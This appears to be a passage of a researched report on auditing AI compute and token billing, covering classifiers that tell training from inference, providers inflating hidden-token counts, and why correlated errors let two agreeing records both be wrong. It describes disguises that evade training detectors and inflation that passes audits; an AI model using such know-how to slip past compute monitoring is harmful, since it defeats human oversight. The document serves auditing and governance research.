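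Kimpson also wants auditors to witness the reference recordings and spread them over several sessions. In a rougher check, a reference taken from about four minutes of a single run flagged 29% of decode windows from other days. An auditor who owns the sensor but lets the operator control the reference recordings therefore still depends on the operator.

### Telling training from inference

Other researchers build classifiers from labelled examples of training and inference. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings from Nvidia's software, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once a second. They collected about 117 GPU-hours of data on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. In their baseline test, before they tried to deceive the classifier, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

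It also wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second windows that contained no training. If 1% of a fleet's chips were secretly being used for training, about three in four of the chips it flagged would be false positives.

Rahman and Tajdari then invented 20 families of disguises over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. It recognised every disguise once it had been trained on examples. In the hardest test, an opponent who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked used new disguises, and the classifier's detection rate fell to between 43% and 87%.

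These results hold only if no one has falsified the counter readings. An operator who controls the software could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. In the study, only the power reading had a second source, a smart plug on one desktop computer.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a current probe outside the chip to record 930 five-second traces on one H200, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Training stood out most when the chip updated the model's weights, a step that depends mainly on memory speed and briefly lowers the power draw.

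They recorded another 680 traces of training under four disguises. When the classifier had no examples of the disguise being tested, it still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule that checks for the dip. The disguises also cut training speed by 28–69%.

Software can falsify a chip's counters without changing the chip's work, but the operator can fool a probe that the auditor owns only by changing that work, which usually slows it down. But the auditor needs physical access to every chip with a probe and, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, probably a continuous presence on site.

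Classifiers may also do badly on recordings from another experiment. Kimpson tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, on the same type of chip. One recognised all three runs with training alongside inference, but also labelled every window of prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of prefill windows but missed the hardest run completely. An auditor couldn't have known in advance which mistake to expect.

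*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model's attempts at a task are inference.

### When a customer can count its own tokens

A customer can check a token bill independently only if it holds the text and knows how the seller splits text into tokens.

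| Item on the bill | What the customer holds | Does it have a second count? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own prompt | The full text | Yes, if the seller's method of splitting text is public |
| Visible reply | The full text | Nearly, because the same text can be split in more than one way |
| Hidden reasoning | A summary at most | No |
| Discount for cached input | The text, but no record of what the seller had cached | Of the tokens, but not of the discount |
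| Calls made through a broker | Whatever its own software logged | Only for the calls in that log |

Hidden reasoning can be a large part of the bill. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes one request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills at the same rate as visible output. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term *token inflation* for increasing such counts without necessarily improving the answer, which a seller can do most simply by reporting a larger number.

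Some proposed audits don't require the customer to see the reasoning. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider commits to a record of the hidden reasoning, and a third party checks the token count and whether the content is relevant to the answer. This detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%. The predictive audit estimates the amount of reasoning from the question and answer alone, and flags bills far from the estimate.

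Both audits can fail against a provider that knows how they work. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inflated token counts by 1,469% on average without failing CoIn's checks, enough to turn an honest $100 charge for reasoning into about $1,569. They reached 247% against the predictive audit when the auditor relied on data from the provider. In both cases, the auditor has no independent record and can judge only whether the provider's count is plausible given other material from the same provider.

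*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how an auditor with access to the model can estimate the average number of tokens the model uses for a given text and compare it with the provider's reports. About 70 queries were enough to identify a provider that misreported its counts. But Hoque and colleagues inflated token counts by 50.85% without a statistical audit detecting it, even when the customer could read all the reasoning. They exploited the fact that the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. They conclude that ensuring an honest count requires evidence outside the provider's control, such as a third party running the same request again.

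Some evidence comes from real services. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite audits that found billing deviations of up to 62.8% at commercial gateways, which pass customers' requests on to model providers. They also looked for padding, in which a provider secretly makes the model write longer replies. They sent each question twice, once unchanged and once with an addition that encourages a longer answer. The addition normally makes the reply much longer, but it has much less effect if the provider is already padding.

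In tests on four open models, this method had an average detection rate of 85.1% and a false-positive rate below 2%. When the researchers applied it to 15 real services, seven showed signs of padding. At a 2% rate, 15 honest services would produce 0.3 false positives on average, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Some of the seven may have added instructions to improve their answers, which the researchers also count as padding if the customer doesn't know. They assume that the token counts are correct, so a customer's own tally would match a padded bill exactly.

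When a broker handles the calls, a bill can be wrong even if its total is correct. Suppose a customer's software makes two calls of 5,000 tokens each, and the broker bills the first one twice and leaves out the second. The total is right and the receipt is genuine, but the bill misstates which calls were made. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, designed a system that catches this by matching calls to receipts one by one. The customer's software, the broker and the provider sign records as they hand over each call, and a party to a handover can send its copy directly to the auditor.

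In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent queries that had valid signatures. The system took 54 to 66 milliseconds to process each request. It can't find a call if nobody submits a record of it, so the provider's copy helps against a dishonest broker, but not if the broker and provider agree to hide the same call.

### From one chip to a fleet

One alarm in 8.8 hours is manageable for a single chip, but 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 alarms an hour. A large training run uses many chips at once, so an auditor could wait until many of them raise the alarm together. Kimpson's experiment had only one chip and couldn't test this. A company that serves many models would also need reference recordings for each kind of work, and Kimpson didn't test how the effort grows with the number of kinds.

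Training on several chips may be easier to detect. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, in machines with up to eight. They suggest that traffic between chips provides additional clues.

For whole facilities, the evidence comes from simulations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter at a data center and looked for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training, tracking it as it sped up or slowed down. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but the method caught 87% of the runs after a full day. In a small real training test, that disguise also required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

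The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. According to Parshall, smart meters at American businesses collect data every 15 minutes or every hour, so an auditor couldn't find the rhythm in the electricity company's billing data. Total energy use is a poor substitute. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that it limits hidden computation only weakly.

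Ordinary work, such as running large batches of prompts through a model, can produce a similar rhythm, and the simulation may not represent such work well. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from earlier research based on published measurements, but they built the model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against real traces. Facility-scale measurements are proprietary, and the team is still planning an experiment with many chips and an external meter. The experiment needs many chips because most of the rhythm comes from chips working in step. On a single A100, the rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

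### The missing field study

No large AI developer or cloud provider appears to have published a comparison of the developer's logs with the provider's metering, which is the most basic check on GPU-hours.

Without such a study, auditors have to guess how much two honestly kept records usually differ. If each record's error were 5% instead of the 1% assumed in the running example, the developer could hide about 4.5 million GPU-hours, a fifth of its rented compute, while keeping the discrepancy within a threshold of three standard errors.

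The companies already have the data and presumably compare records when they disagree about an invoice. But those comparisons only settle how much the customer owes. If a developer pays for a training run and leaves it out of the log it shows auditors, neither company has a reason to dispute the bill.

A useful study would cover several months at more than one provider and report the cause of each gap between the records. The researchers should also remove some known jobs from one record without telling the people comparing the records. Otherwise, a small gap could mean either that both records are accurate or that the same jobs are missing from both.

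## Why an error shared by both records leaves no difference

Two records can agree because both are right or because both are wrong by the same amount. Comparing them doesn't show which, because subtracting one from the other cancels any error they share.

### How the shared error cancels

Let T be the true number of GPU-hours. Each record equals the truth, plus a shared error c, plus an error of its own:

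a = T + c + e(a)

b = T + c + e(b)

The discrepancy is then:

d = a − b = e(a) − e(b)

Both T and c have dropped out, so the discrepancy depends only on the errors the records don't share.

In the running example, the cloud provider bills for 21.6 million GPU-hours and the developer logs 20.9 million. Suppose the developer actually had 12,500 chips for the 90 days, or 27 million GPU-hours. The provider's billing software and the developer's scheduler both take their list of chips from one inventory file, and someone left 2,500 chips out of it. Both records therefore omit the same 20% of the chips, and the gap between them is still 700,000 GPU-hours. The missing chips account for 5.4 million GPU-hours, nearly eight times the gap. At 40% utilization, they could have done 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter as much as the declared training run.

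The size of the shared error makes no difference to the alarm. Suppose each record also has an independent random error of 1%, and the alarm threshold is three standard errors, or 4.2% of the bill. The chance of an alarm is then:

| Size of the fault | If only one record has it | If both records have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.27% |
| 5% | 70% | 0.27% |
| 20% | Almost 100% | 0.27% |

The last column is the false-alarm rate. Any alarm there comes from the records' random errors, not the fault.

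Comparing the records more often doesn't reveal the shared error c. Weekly tests, cusum scores and block-by-block comparisons all start from the difference between the two records, and c cancels out of that difference. They could detect a shared fault only if it entered one record before the other, for example because a faulty software update reached the developer a week before it reached the provider.

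A shared fault cancels completely only if it is the same size in both records. If the bill leaves out 2,500 chips and the log leaves out 2,600, the extra 100 chips add 216,000 GPU-hours to the gap, or 1% of the bill. Someone who traced those 100 chips might find the other 2,500, but those 2,500 add nothing to the gap. A wrong conversion factor instead multiplies both totals. If it makes both 20% too low, the gap in GPU-hours also shrinks by 20% but remains the same percentage of the bill.

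### Errors that partly overlap

Many pairs of records probably share some of their error but not all of it. The *correlation*, r, measures the overlap. It is 0 when the two errors have no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 when they always do so in step. If both records have the same standard error s, then:

standard error of the difference = s × √(2(1 − r))

standard error of the average = s × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

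Both formulas come from adding variances, which are squared standard errors. Each record contributes s². The overlap subtracts 2rs² from the variance of the difference, because shared errors cancel there, and adds 2rs² to the variance of the sum, because shared errors accumulate. The average is half the sum, so its variance is a quarter as large.

If the errors in the two records are correlated because of a single shared source, the correlation r is that source's share of each record's error variance. If each record has a standard error of 1% and r is 0.8, the shared part of the error has a standard error of 0.89% and each record's own part has one of 0.45%.

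Averaging two records with independent errors cuts the error by 29%. At a correlation of 0.8, it cuts the error by only 5%. Adding more records of the same kind doesn't help much, because for n records:

variance of the average = r × s² + (1 − r) × s² ÷ n

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first stays at r × s² however many records the auditor collects. As a fraction of one record's error, the error of the average is:

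| Number of records | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Any number of records with a correlation of 0.2 is worth at most five independent ones. At 0.8, the maximum is 1.25.

Even a tiny correlation between errors matters when thousands of readings are averaged. If the power sensors of 10,000 chips had independent errors of 5%, the error in their average would be 0.05%, but a correlation of just 0.01 between those errors would raise it to about 0.5%.

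### Why close agreement is weak evidence

Correlated errors make a fault in one record easier to find. If the errors in the running example have a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.4% of the bill to 0.63%. The same 3.2% gap then rises from 2.3 standard errors to 5.1, above the usual threshold of three. If the developer had left 700,000 GPU-hours out of its log, the auditor's chance of missing the omission would fall from about 75% to 2%.

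Engineers sometimes use this effect on purpose. They send a signal as the difference between two neighbouring wires, so that interference picked up by both cancels. They need only the difference, but an auditor usually wants to know the total. The same correlation makes a fault in one record easier to find by comparing the two, but it raises the error of the averaged total from 0.71% to 0.95%.

Past gaps don't reveal which situation the auditor is in. Each of these pairs would produce gaps of the same typical size:

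| Error of each record | Correlation | Typical gap | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 0 | 0.63% | 0.32% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| 4.5% | 0.99 | 0.63% | 4.5% |

The spread of past gaps between the two records is enough to set an alarm threshold, because the false-alarm rate depends only on that spread. But we can't use the spread alone to determine how accurate the records are.

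An auditor without a history of gaps between the records has to guess how correlated their errors are. If the auditor assumes independent errors when the correlation is really 0.8, the threshold will be more than twice as high as it needs to be. If the auditor assumes 0.8 when the errors are really independent, the threshold will be so low that about 18% of honest comparisons exceed it.

Close agreement rules out some faults. Suppose that before comparing the records, the auditor believes there is a 90% chance that both are complete, a 5% chance that only one is missing a fifth of the work, and a 5% chance that both are missing the same fifth. If the records then agree closely, the auditor can practically rule out an omission from only one of them. The chance that both are complete rises from 90% to 94.7%, and the chance of a shared omission rises from 5% to 5.3%. The odds that the records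 are complete rather than missing the same work remain 18 to 1, as they were before the comparison.

### The beta-factor model

Correlation is useful for describing everyday errors. For outright failures, safety engineers often use a simpler model that divides the failures of *channels* into separate and shared ones. For compute records, a channel would be the whole path from the physical event to the stored figure, including sensors, software and the people in charge of them. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause makes two or more channels fail. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reserves the term *common-mode failure* for cases in which the channels also fail in the same way. These cases are the most likely to leave no discrepancy.

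The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that are common-cause failures. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides, also describes it as the probability that a failure is shared, given that the channel has failed. If each of two channels fails with probability Q, the probability that both fail is:

P(both fail) = β × Q + ((1 − β) × Q)²

The first term is the shared failures, and the second is the chance that two separate failures happen to coincide.

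Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing in any month. If the failures were independent, both channels would fail in 0.01% of months. If 10% of each channel's failures are shared, shared failures occur in 0.1% of months and separate failures coincide in another 0.008%, for a total of about 0.11%. Both channels therefore fail in the same month about eleven times as often as an auditor who assumes independence would expect.

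| β | Months in which both channels fail | Compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | – |
| 1% | 0.020% | 2 times |
| 5% | 0.059% | 6 times |
| 10% | 0.108% | 11 times |
| 20% | 0.206% | 21 times |

Once shared failures dominate, reducing each channel's separate failures helps little. Halving them in the 10% example lowers the chance that both channels fail only from 0.108% to 0.102%. With a third channel of the same kind, the chance that all three fail is 0.100%. If failures were independent, adding the third channel would make a complete failure a hundred times rarer.

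IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 questions for choosing β, covering matters such as physical separation, differences in design and staff training. According to Rausand, the resulting values range from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys published in 1987, allows values from 0.01% to 30%.

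Values from real equipment can be higher than designers assume. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, concentrating on dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed. They suggested values of 11% to 20% for different kinds of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. For process transmitters, which report quantities such as pressure and temperature, they suggested 15% instead of 6%. If each transmitter has a 1% chance of failing, the higher value more than doubles the chance that both transmitters in a pair fail.

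These numbers are at best a rough guide for compute records, because scheduler logs and bills don't wear out as valves do. Still, they suggest that an auditor shouldn't assume β is close to zero just because two channels look separate.

The model also holds the total failure rate constant, so lowering β to represent an improvement to the system raises the rate of separate failures. Rausand calls this behaviour strange and says people often forget to correct for it. If an auditor removes half of the shared causes in the 10% example, each channel's failure rate should fall from 1% to 0.95%, but changing only β would leave it at 1%.

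β is also limited because it measures how often channels fail together but not how large their errors are. If one cause makes a log omit 20% of the work and a bill omit 5%, this counts as a shared failure in the model, but the auditor would still see a large discrepancy. Two separate failures will also usually leave a discrepancy, because the errors are unlikely to be the same size.

### What the alpha-factor model adds

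With three or more channels, the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause makes all of them fail. In practice, one cause may affect two channels and leave the third working. The *alpha-factor model* therefore has a separate number for each possibility. For a group of m channels, α(k) is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k channels fail:

α(k) = n(k) ÷ (n(1) + n(2) + … + n(m))

Here n(k) is the number of recorded events in which exactly k channels failed.

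Suppose an auditor has data on 100 failure events in groups of three records. In 90 of them one record failed, in eight two failed together, and in two all three failed. That is 112 individual failures (90 + 16 + 6), of which 22, or about 20%, were shared. If each record fails in 1% of months, the two models predict:

| Shared failure | Beta-factor model | Alpha-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two records fail together | Never | 0.21% of months |
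| All three records fail together | 0.20% of months | 0.05% of months |

The beta-factor model overstates shared failures of all three records almost fourfold and leaves out shared failures of only two. Failures of two records may mislead an auditor more. If the bill and the log both miss 2,500 chips that an electricity-based count includes, the bill's total is 21.6 million GPU-hours, the log's is 20.9 million and the electricity-based total is 27 million. An auditor who trusted the two similar totals would reject the electricity-based count, which is the only correct one.

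*Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (NRC, 2025), a handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses alpha factors in the agency's models of nuclear plants. But it says the beta-factor model may be useful when there is little or no information about common-cause failures. There is little such information for AI compute records, so an auditor would probably have to start with the beta-factor model and test a range of values for β.

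A newer version calculates separate alpha factors for different causes. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) reports that, on average, about 2% of failure events in a pair of components affect both, compared with 22% of those caused by extreme environmental stress.

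Wishart and colleagues would model such environmental failures as a direct consequence of the event that causes the stress, rather than include them in a general average. Likewise, an auditor who knows that the bill and the log use the same inventory file should treat an error in that file as a single event that affects both, and use β only for unidentified shared causes.

### Why the overlap is hard to measure

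Shared failures are rare even when they are the main risk. In the example with a 1% failure rate and a β of 10%, one pair of channels would have a shared failure about once every 1,000 months, or 83 years. An auditor would need to monitor about 400 similar pairs for two years to observe ten shared failures, and even ten would give only a rough estimate.

The nuclear industry pools data from many plants but still doesn't have enough. Ma and colleagues report that the US database contains 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001 but only 13 for 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety, but they expect it to make the factors harder to estimate.

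When data are this sparse, the result depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) gives the example of a system with four components and 36 failure events. A single component failed in 35 of the events, and two failed together in the other. All four never failed together, but that doesn't rule it out, so the analyst combines the data with a *prior*, a starting estimate that works like a number of imaginary earlier events.

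With a prior that treats failures of all four components as rare and counts as much as ten events, the estimated share of such failures is 0.1%. With a prior that treats failures of one, two, three and four components as equally likely and counts as much as four events, the estimate is 2.5%. The estimates differ by a factor of 23 even though they use the same 36 events, which Troffaes and colleagues call "somewhat alarming". They recommend using a range of priors and reporting the lowest and highest results.

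Dividing the data by cause makes the problem worse. According to Wishart and colleagues, about a quarter of the entries in the causal data set have an error factor above 20, which usually means the top of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle value. They would treat these entries as undetermined and leave them out.

The method of counting matters too. Hauge and colleagues had 54 dangerous failures of level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is. Of these, 41 were separate and 13 belonged to three common-cause events, with nine, two and two failures. They show three ways to estimate β from these data:

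- Dividing all 13 shared failures by the 54 failures gives 24%.
- Counting each common-cause event as only two failures, however many transmitters it affected, gives 13%.
- Assuming that the transmitters were in groups of nine, and estimating how likely one failure was to be accompanied by a failure in another given transmitter, gives 18%.

A single event had a large influence on the first estimate. Without the nine failures that happened together, it would have been 9%.

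Software may be even harder to model. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found no consensus method for modelling the reliability of software in nuclear plants. Two copies of the same program will normally make the same mistake when given the same input, so a β based on mechanical parts could be far too low for two records produced by the same software.

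Auditors who compare compute records also cannot count the shared failures that leave no discrepancy. Over 1,000 months in the example, they would expect to find about 18 failures that affected one record and miss the one that affected both. If they calculated β from the discrepancies, they would get zero.

Operators of the oil and gas installations typically tested the equipment every year instead of depending on such comparisons, so they could discover that two valves were stuck even though both were in the same position. An auditor could similarly run a job of known size and check that it appears correctly in both records. But a job on a listed chip won't reveal chips missing from the list, so the auditor would also have to count the machines in the building.

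The correlation between everyday errors is just as hard to find from the records alone. A third record doesn't necessarily help, because the formula for separating the errors of three records assumes the errors are independent. Suppose all three records have a 1% error, but the errors in the bill and the log have a correlation of 0.8. The formula would give an error of 0.45% for each of those two and 1.3% for the third. It attributes the shared error to the independent record, which then looks three times as noisy as the other two.

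Tests with known amounts of work avoid this problem, because the auditor can calculate each record's error directly. But it takes many tests to estimate the correlation between the two records' errors precisely. If 20 tests gave a correlation of 0.8, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.92. The auditor should also look at the average error, because a constant error doesn't affect the correlation. If two records always miss the same 20% of the work, their errors could still have a correlation of zero.

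## What redundant instruments in other fields have shown

Auditors of AI compute have almost no data on how often two records fail together, but airlines, chemical plants and nuclear power stations have relied on redundant instruments for decades. Their experience shows how much an extra measurement can help and what can make it useless.

### Spare satellites

A GPS receiver finds its distance from a satellite by timing the satellite's signal. It needs at least four satellites because it has to solve for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. With four distances, it can normally compute a position even if one distance is wrong. With a fifth satellite, it can check whether a single position fits all five distances.

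According to the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995), five satellites may be enough to reveal a large error, but the receiver needs six to identify the faulty satellite. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn, and the remaining five will agree only when the faulty one is left out. This doesn't work with five satellites, because any four will agree.

Aircraft receivers do this automatically with a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). The US aviation regulator notes that an altimeter based on air pressure can take the place of one satellite (FAA, 2009).

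One or two spare satellites give a GPS receiver a lot of protection because separate faults rarely coincide. *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (Walter, Blanch and colleagues, 2019) cites a specified rate for GPS of 10^-5 faults per satellite per hour, or one fault per satellite about every 11 years. If a fault lasts an hour on average and a receiver has ten satellites in view, the chance that at least one is faulty at any moment is 0.01%. If the faults are independent, the chance that two are faulty at once is about one in 220 million.

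Many faults in GPS satellites are independent because each satellite has its own clocks and transmitter. But the same ground stations send data to all the satellites, so one mistake there can affect many of them. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) assumes that this never happens. Walter and colleagues accept that assumption for horizontal navigation, where aviation has relied on it for more than 20 years, but not for guiding an aircraft's descent to a runway.

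An advanced version of RAIM will therefore also use satellites from other countries' systems, which have different developers and operators. Walter and colleagues looked for errors these systems could still have in common and found one possible source, predictions of the Earth's orientation. In the worst case, wrong predictions could make the signals from all the satellites consistent with the same false position. The researchers consider the risk negligible, partly because each system gets its predictions from a separate organisation.

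An auditor with three or more records of one cluster's work can look for the one that doesn't fit, a little as a satellite navigation receiver can with several satellites. The receiver can also calculate its own clock error, even though that error affects every distance it measures. Because the satellites are in different directions, a change of position makes some distances longer and others shorter, while a clock error changes them all by the same amount. Compute records all measure the same total, so comparing them can't distinguish an omission they share from a smaller total.

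RAIM also assumes that faults are accidents. A developer that controls several records could choose errors that agree.

### Balancing the flow through a pipe

Chemical plants and refineries use *data reconciliation*, which relies on the fact that whatever flows into a junction must also flow out. Suppose a pipe splits into two, with a meter on each branch and one before the split:

| Meter | Reading, tonnes per hour | Standard error | Reconciled value | New standard error |
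|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 100 | 1.0 | 99 | 0.58 |
| First outflow | 60.5 | 0.5 | 60.75 | 0.46 |
| Second outflow | 38 | 0.5 | 38.25 | 0.46 |

The outflows add up to 98.5 tonnes, 1.5 less than the inflow. If the errors are independent, the standard error of this gap is √(1² + 0.5² + 0.5²), or 1.22 tonnes, so the gap could easily come from measurement error. The method closes the gap by adjusting each reading in proportion to the square of its standard error. The inflow meter is the least accurate, so its reading gets two-thirds of the correction. This adjustment cuts the standard error of the inflow estimate by 42% without a better meter.

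A gap of 5 tonnes would be about four standard errors and would suggest a leak or a faulty meter. The balance at one junction can't show which meter is wrong, but a faulty meter between two junctions creates a gap in both balances.

These gains depend on the meters having separate errors. If a technician had calibrated all three with the same faulty instrument, so that they all read 5% low, the gap would shrink from 1.5 tonnes to 1.4 and the balance would look slightly better.

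An auditor can write a similar balance for a cluster:

GPU-hours available = GPU-hours in jobs + idle GPU-hours + GPU-hours under repair

The auditor can do this for the whole site, each building and each rack. But the balance is a check only if someone measures every term. If the developer calculates idle time by subtracting everything else from the total, the two sides will always match, even if the job log leaves out a training run.

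Some people do try to deceive electricity companies. BC Hydro's meter comparisons presumably exposed the cannabis farms because the growers could bypass the meters on their own buildings but could not control the measurement further up the line.

### Ice on three airspeed probes

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft had three airspeed probes. In their *Final Report* (2012), France's accident investigators, the BEA, attributed the start of the accident to a "temporary inconsistency between the measured airspeeds" (quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report*, 2012). Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes.

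The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the flight control system rejected the unreliable data, as designed. The autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly by hand. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, they had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. They raised the nose until the wings stalled, and the aircraft hit the sea within four and a half minutes of leaving its cruising altitude.

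Comparing the probes revealed the fault because the ice did not affect them all equally. But ice could block every airspeed probe the crew had. A comparison can show that several instruments are unreliable without providing the correct value.

The machines in a data center also share power, cooling and a network. Suppose a network fault stops chip counters and rack meters from reporting for six hours at a site with 10,000 busy chips. Both records miss 60,000 GPU-hours of work, so their totals may still agree. The cloud provider's invoice would still include those hours if it charged for reserved time.

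Unlike a pilot, an auditor can spend weeks looking for other evidence. But a developer could switch off reporting to hide a run, so the auditor should check what was running before and after each outage.

AVweb reports that aviation authorities already knew ice could block the probes but had not made replacing them mandatory, so identifying the shared cause had not eliminated it.

### One wrong time from fifteen satellites

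In January 2016, a mistake on the ground spread to many GPS satellites. *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, by Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, describes how 15 satellites broadcast a wrong correction for converting GPS time into Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's standard time. The first wrong broadcast was on the evening of 25 January, and the last satellite returned to normal nearly 14 hours later.

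The January 2016 error in the UTC offset didn't affect navigation, because GPS receivers don't use the offset to calculate their position. But *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017) estimates that many thousands of clocks were wrong by about 13 microseconds. The error disrupted the BBC's digital radio, whose transmitters have to stay synchronized.

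A fault in the ground software caused the GPS time disruptions of 26 January 2016, according to a US Air Force statement reproduced in *GPS Time Disruptions on 26-Jan-2016* (Mujunen, Aatrokoski and colleagues, 2016). The fault appeared when operators retired the oldest satellite. The operators didn't know about the error until users reported it. The Air Force confirmed the problem more than eight hours after the first wrong broadcast.

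The US standards institute NIST had data from about 80 receivers, and only about ten of them were unaffected. NIST also uses pairs of receivers to compare distant clocks. *2016 Report on GPS Time Transfer Activities at NIST* (Lombardi, 2016) reported that these comparisons changed when only one receiver in the pair was wrong, but not when both were, because their errors cancelled. This cancellation is useful for comparing clocks, but it would have misled anyone who used one receiver to check the other.

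At the Metsähovi observatory in Finland, Mujunen and colleagues compare four GPS receivers with hydrogen masers, atomic clocks that keep time without a satellite signal. Three of the receivers jumped by 13 microseconds, at different times. The automatic alarm reported a fault in the atomic clock, because the alarm's designers had assumed that GPS would be right. Staff then saw that both masers in the comparison had kept steady time. If all four receivers had jumped together, a majority vote among the six instruments would have chosen the wrong time.

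Receivers could also have detected the error without a second clock. The faulty correction had a reference date in May 2014, more than 20 months in the past, when the date should have been about three days in the future. Kovach and colleagues found that the error did not affect receivers that checked the date. At least one satellite with correct data was always in view from everywhere on Earth.

In December 2025, the atomic clock that supplied all the internet time servers at a NIST campus jumped by about 10 milliseconds, as Sherman (2025) reported in *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus*. Some servers kept giving out the wrong time because the jump was too small to trigger their automatic response. Across 10,000 chips, this error comes to 100 chip-seconds, or about 0.03 GPU-hours, which is too small to matter in records of GPU-hours.

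The closer parallel for compute records is the shared inventory file that left 2,500 chips out of both the bill and the log. If the developer installed those chips in June and the file dates from May, the auditor can see that it is out of date without comparing any totals. However, a developer could put a new date on an old file to disguise its age, which was not a concern with the GPS software. The auditor should therefore also check delivery papers or count the chips.

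### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Separate teams can make the same mistake without sharing any equipment. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. This should work very well if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests differed between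 programs so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of cases with joint failures would have been 127, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

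Some pairs overlapped far more than that. One program from Virginia failed in 323 cases, and one from Irvine failed in all of them. The Irvine program failed in only 936 cases overall, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3.

Many of the shared faults came from mistakes in geometry or arithmetic. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought the faults arose because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because of the specification.

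The result angered supporters of the method, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and his former students. They argued that the students in the experiment had worked too casually, that the testing was inadequate and the task too small, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

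Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that none of those experiments had tested independence. The critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The reply also cites *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study of 20 programs that confirmed the failures were not independent. One of the critics was on the study's team. Another critic, Michael Lyu, later co-wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk), which still calls fault correlation "a debatable topic".

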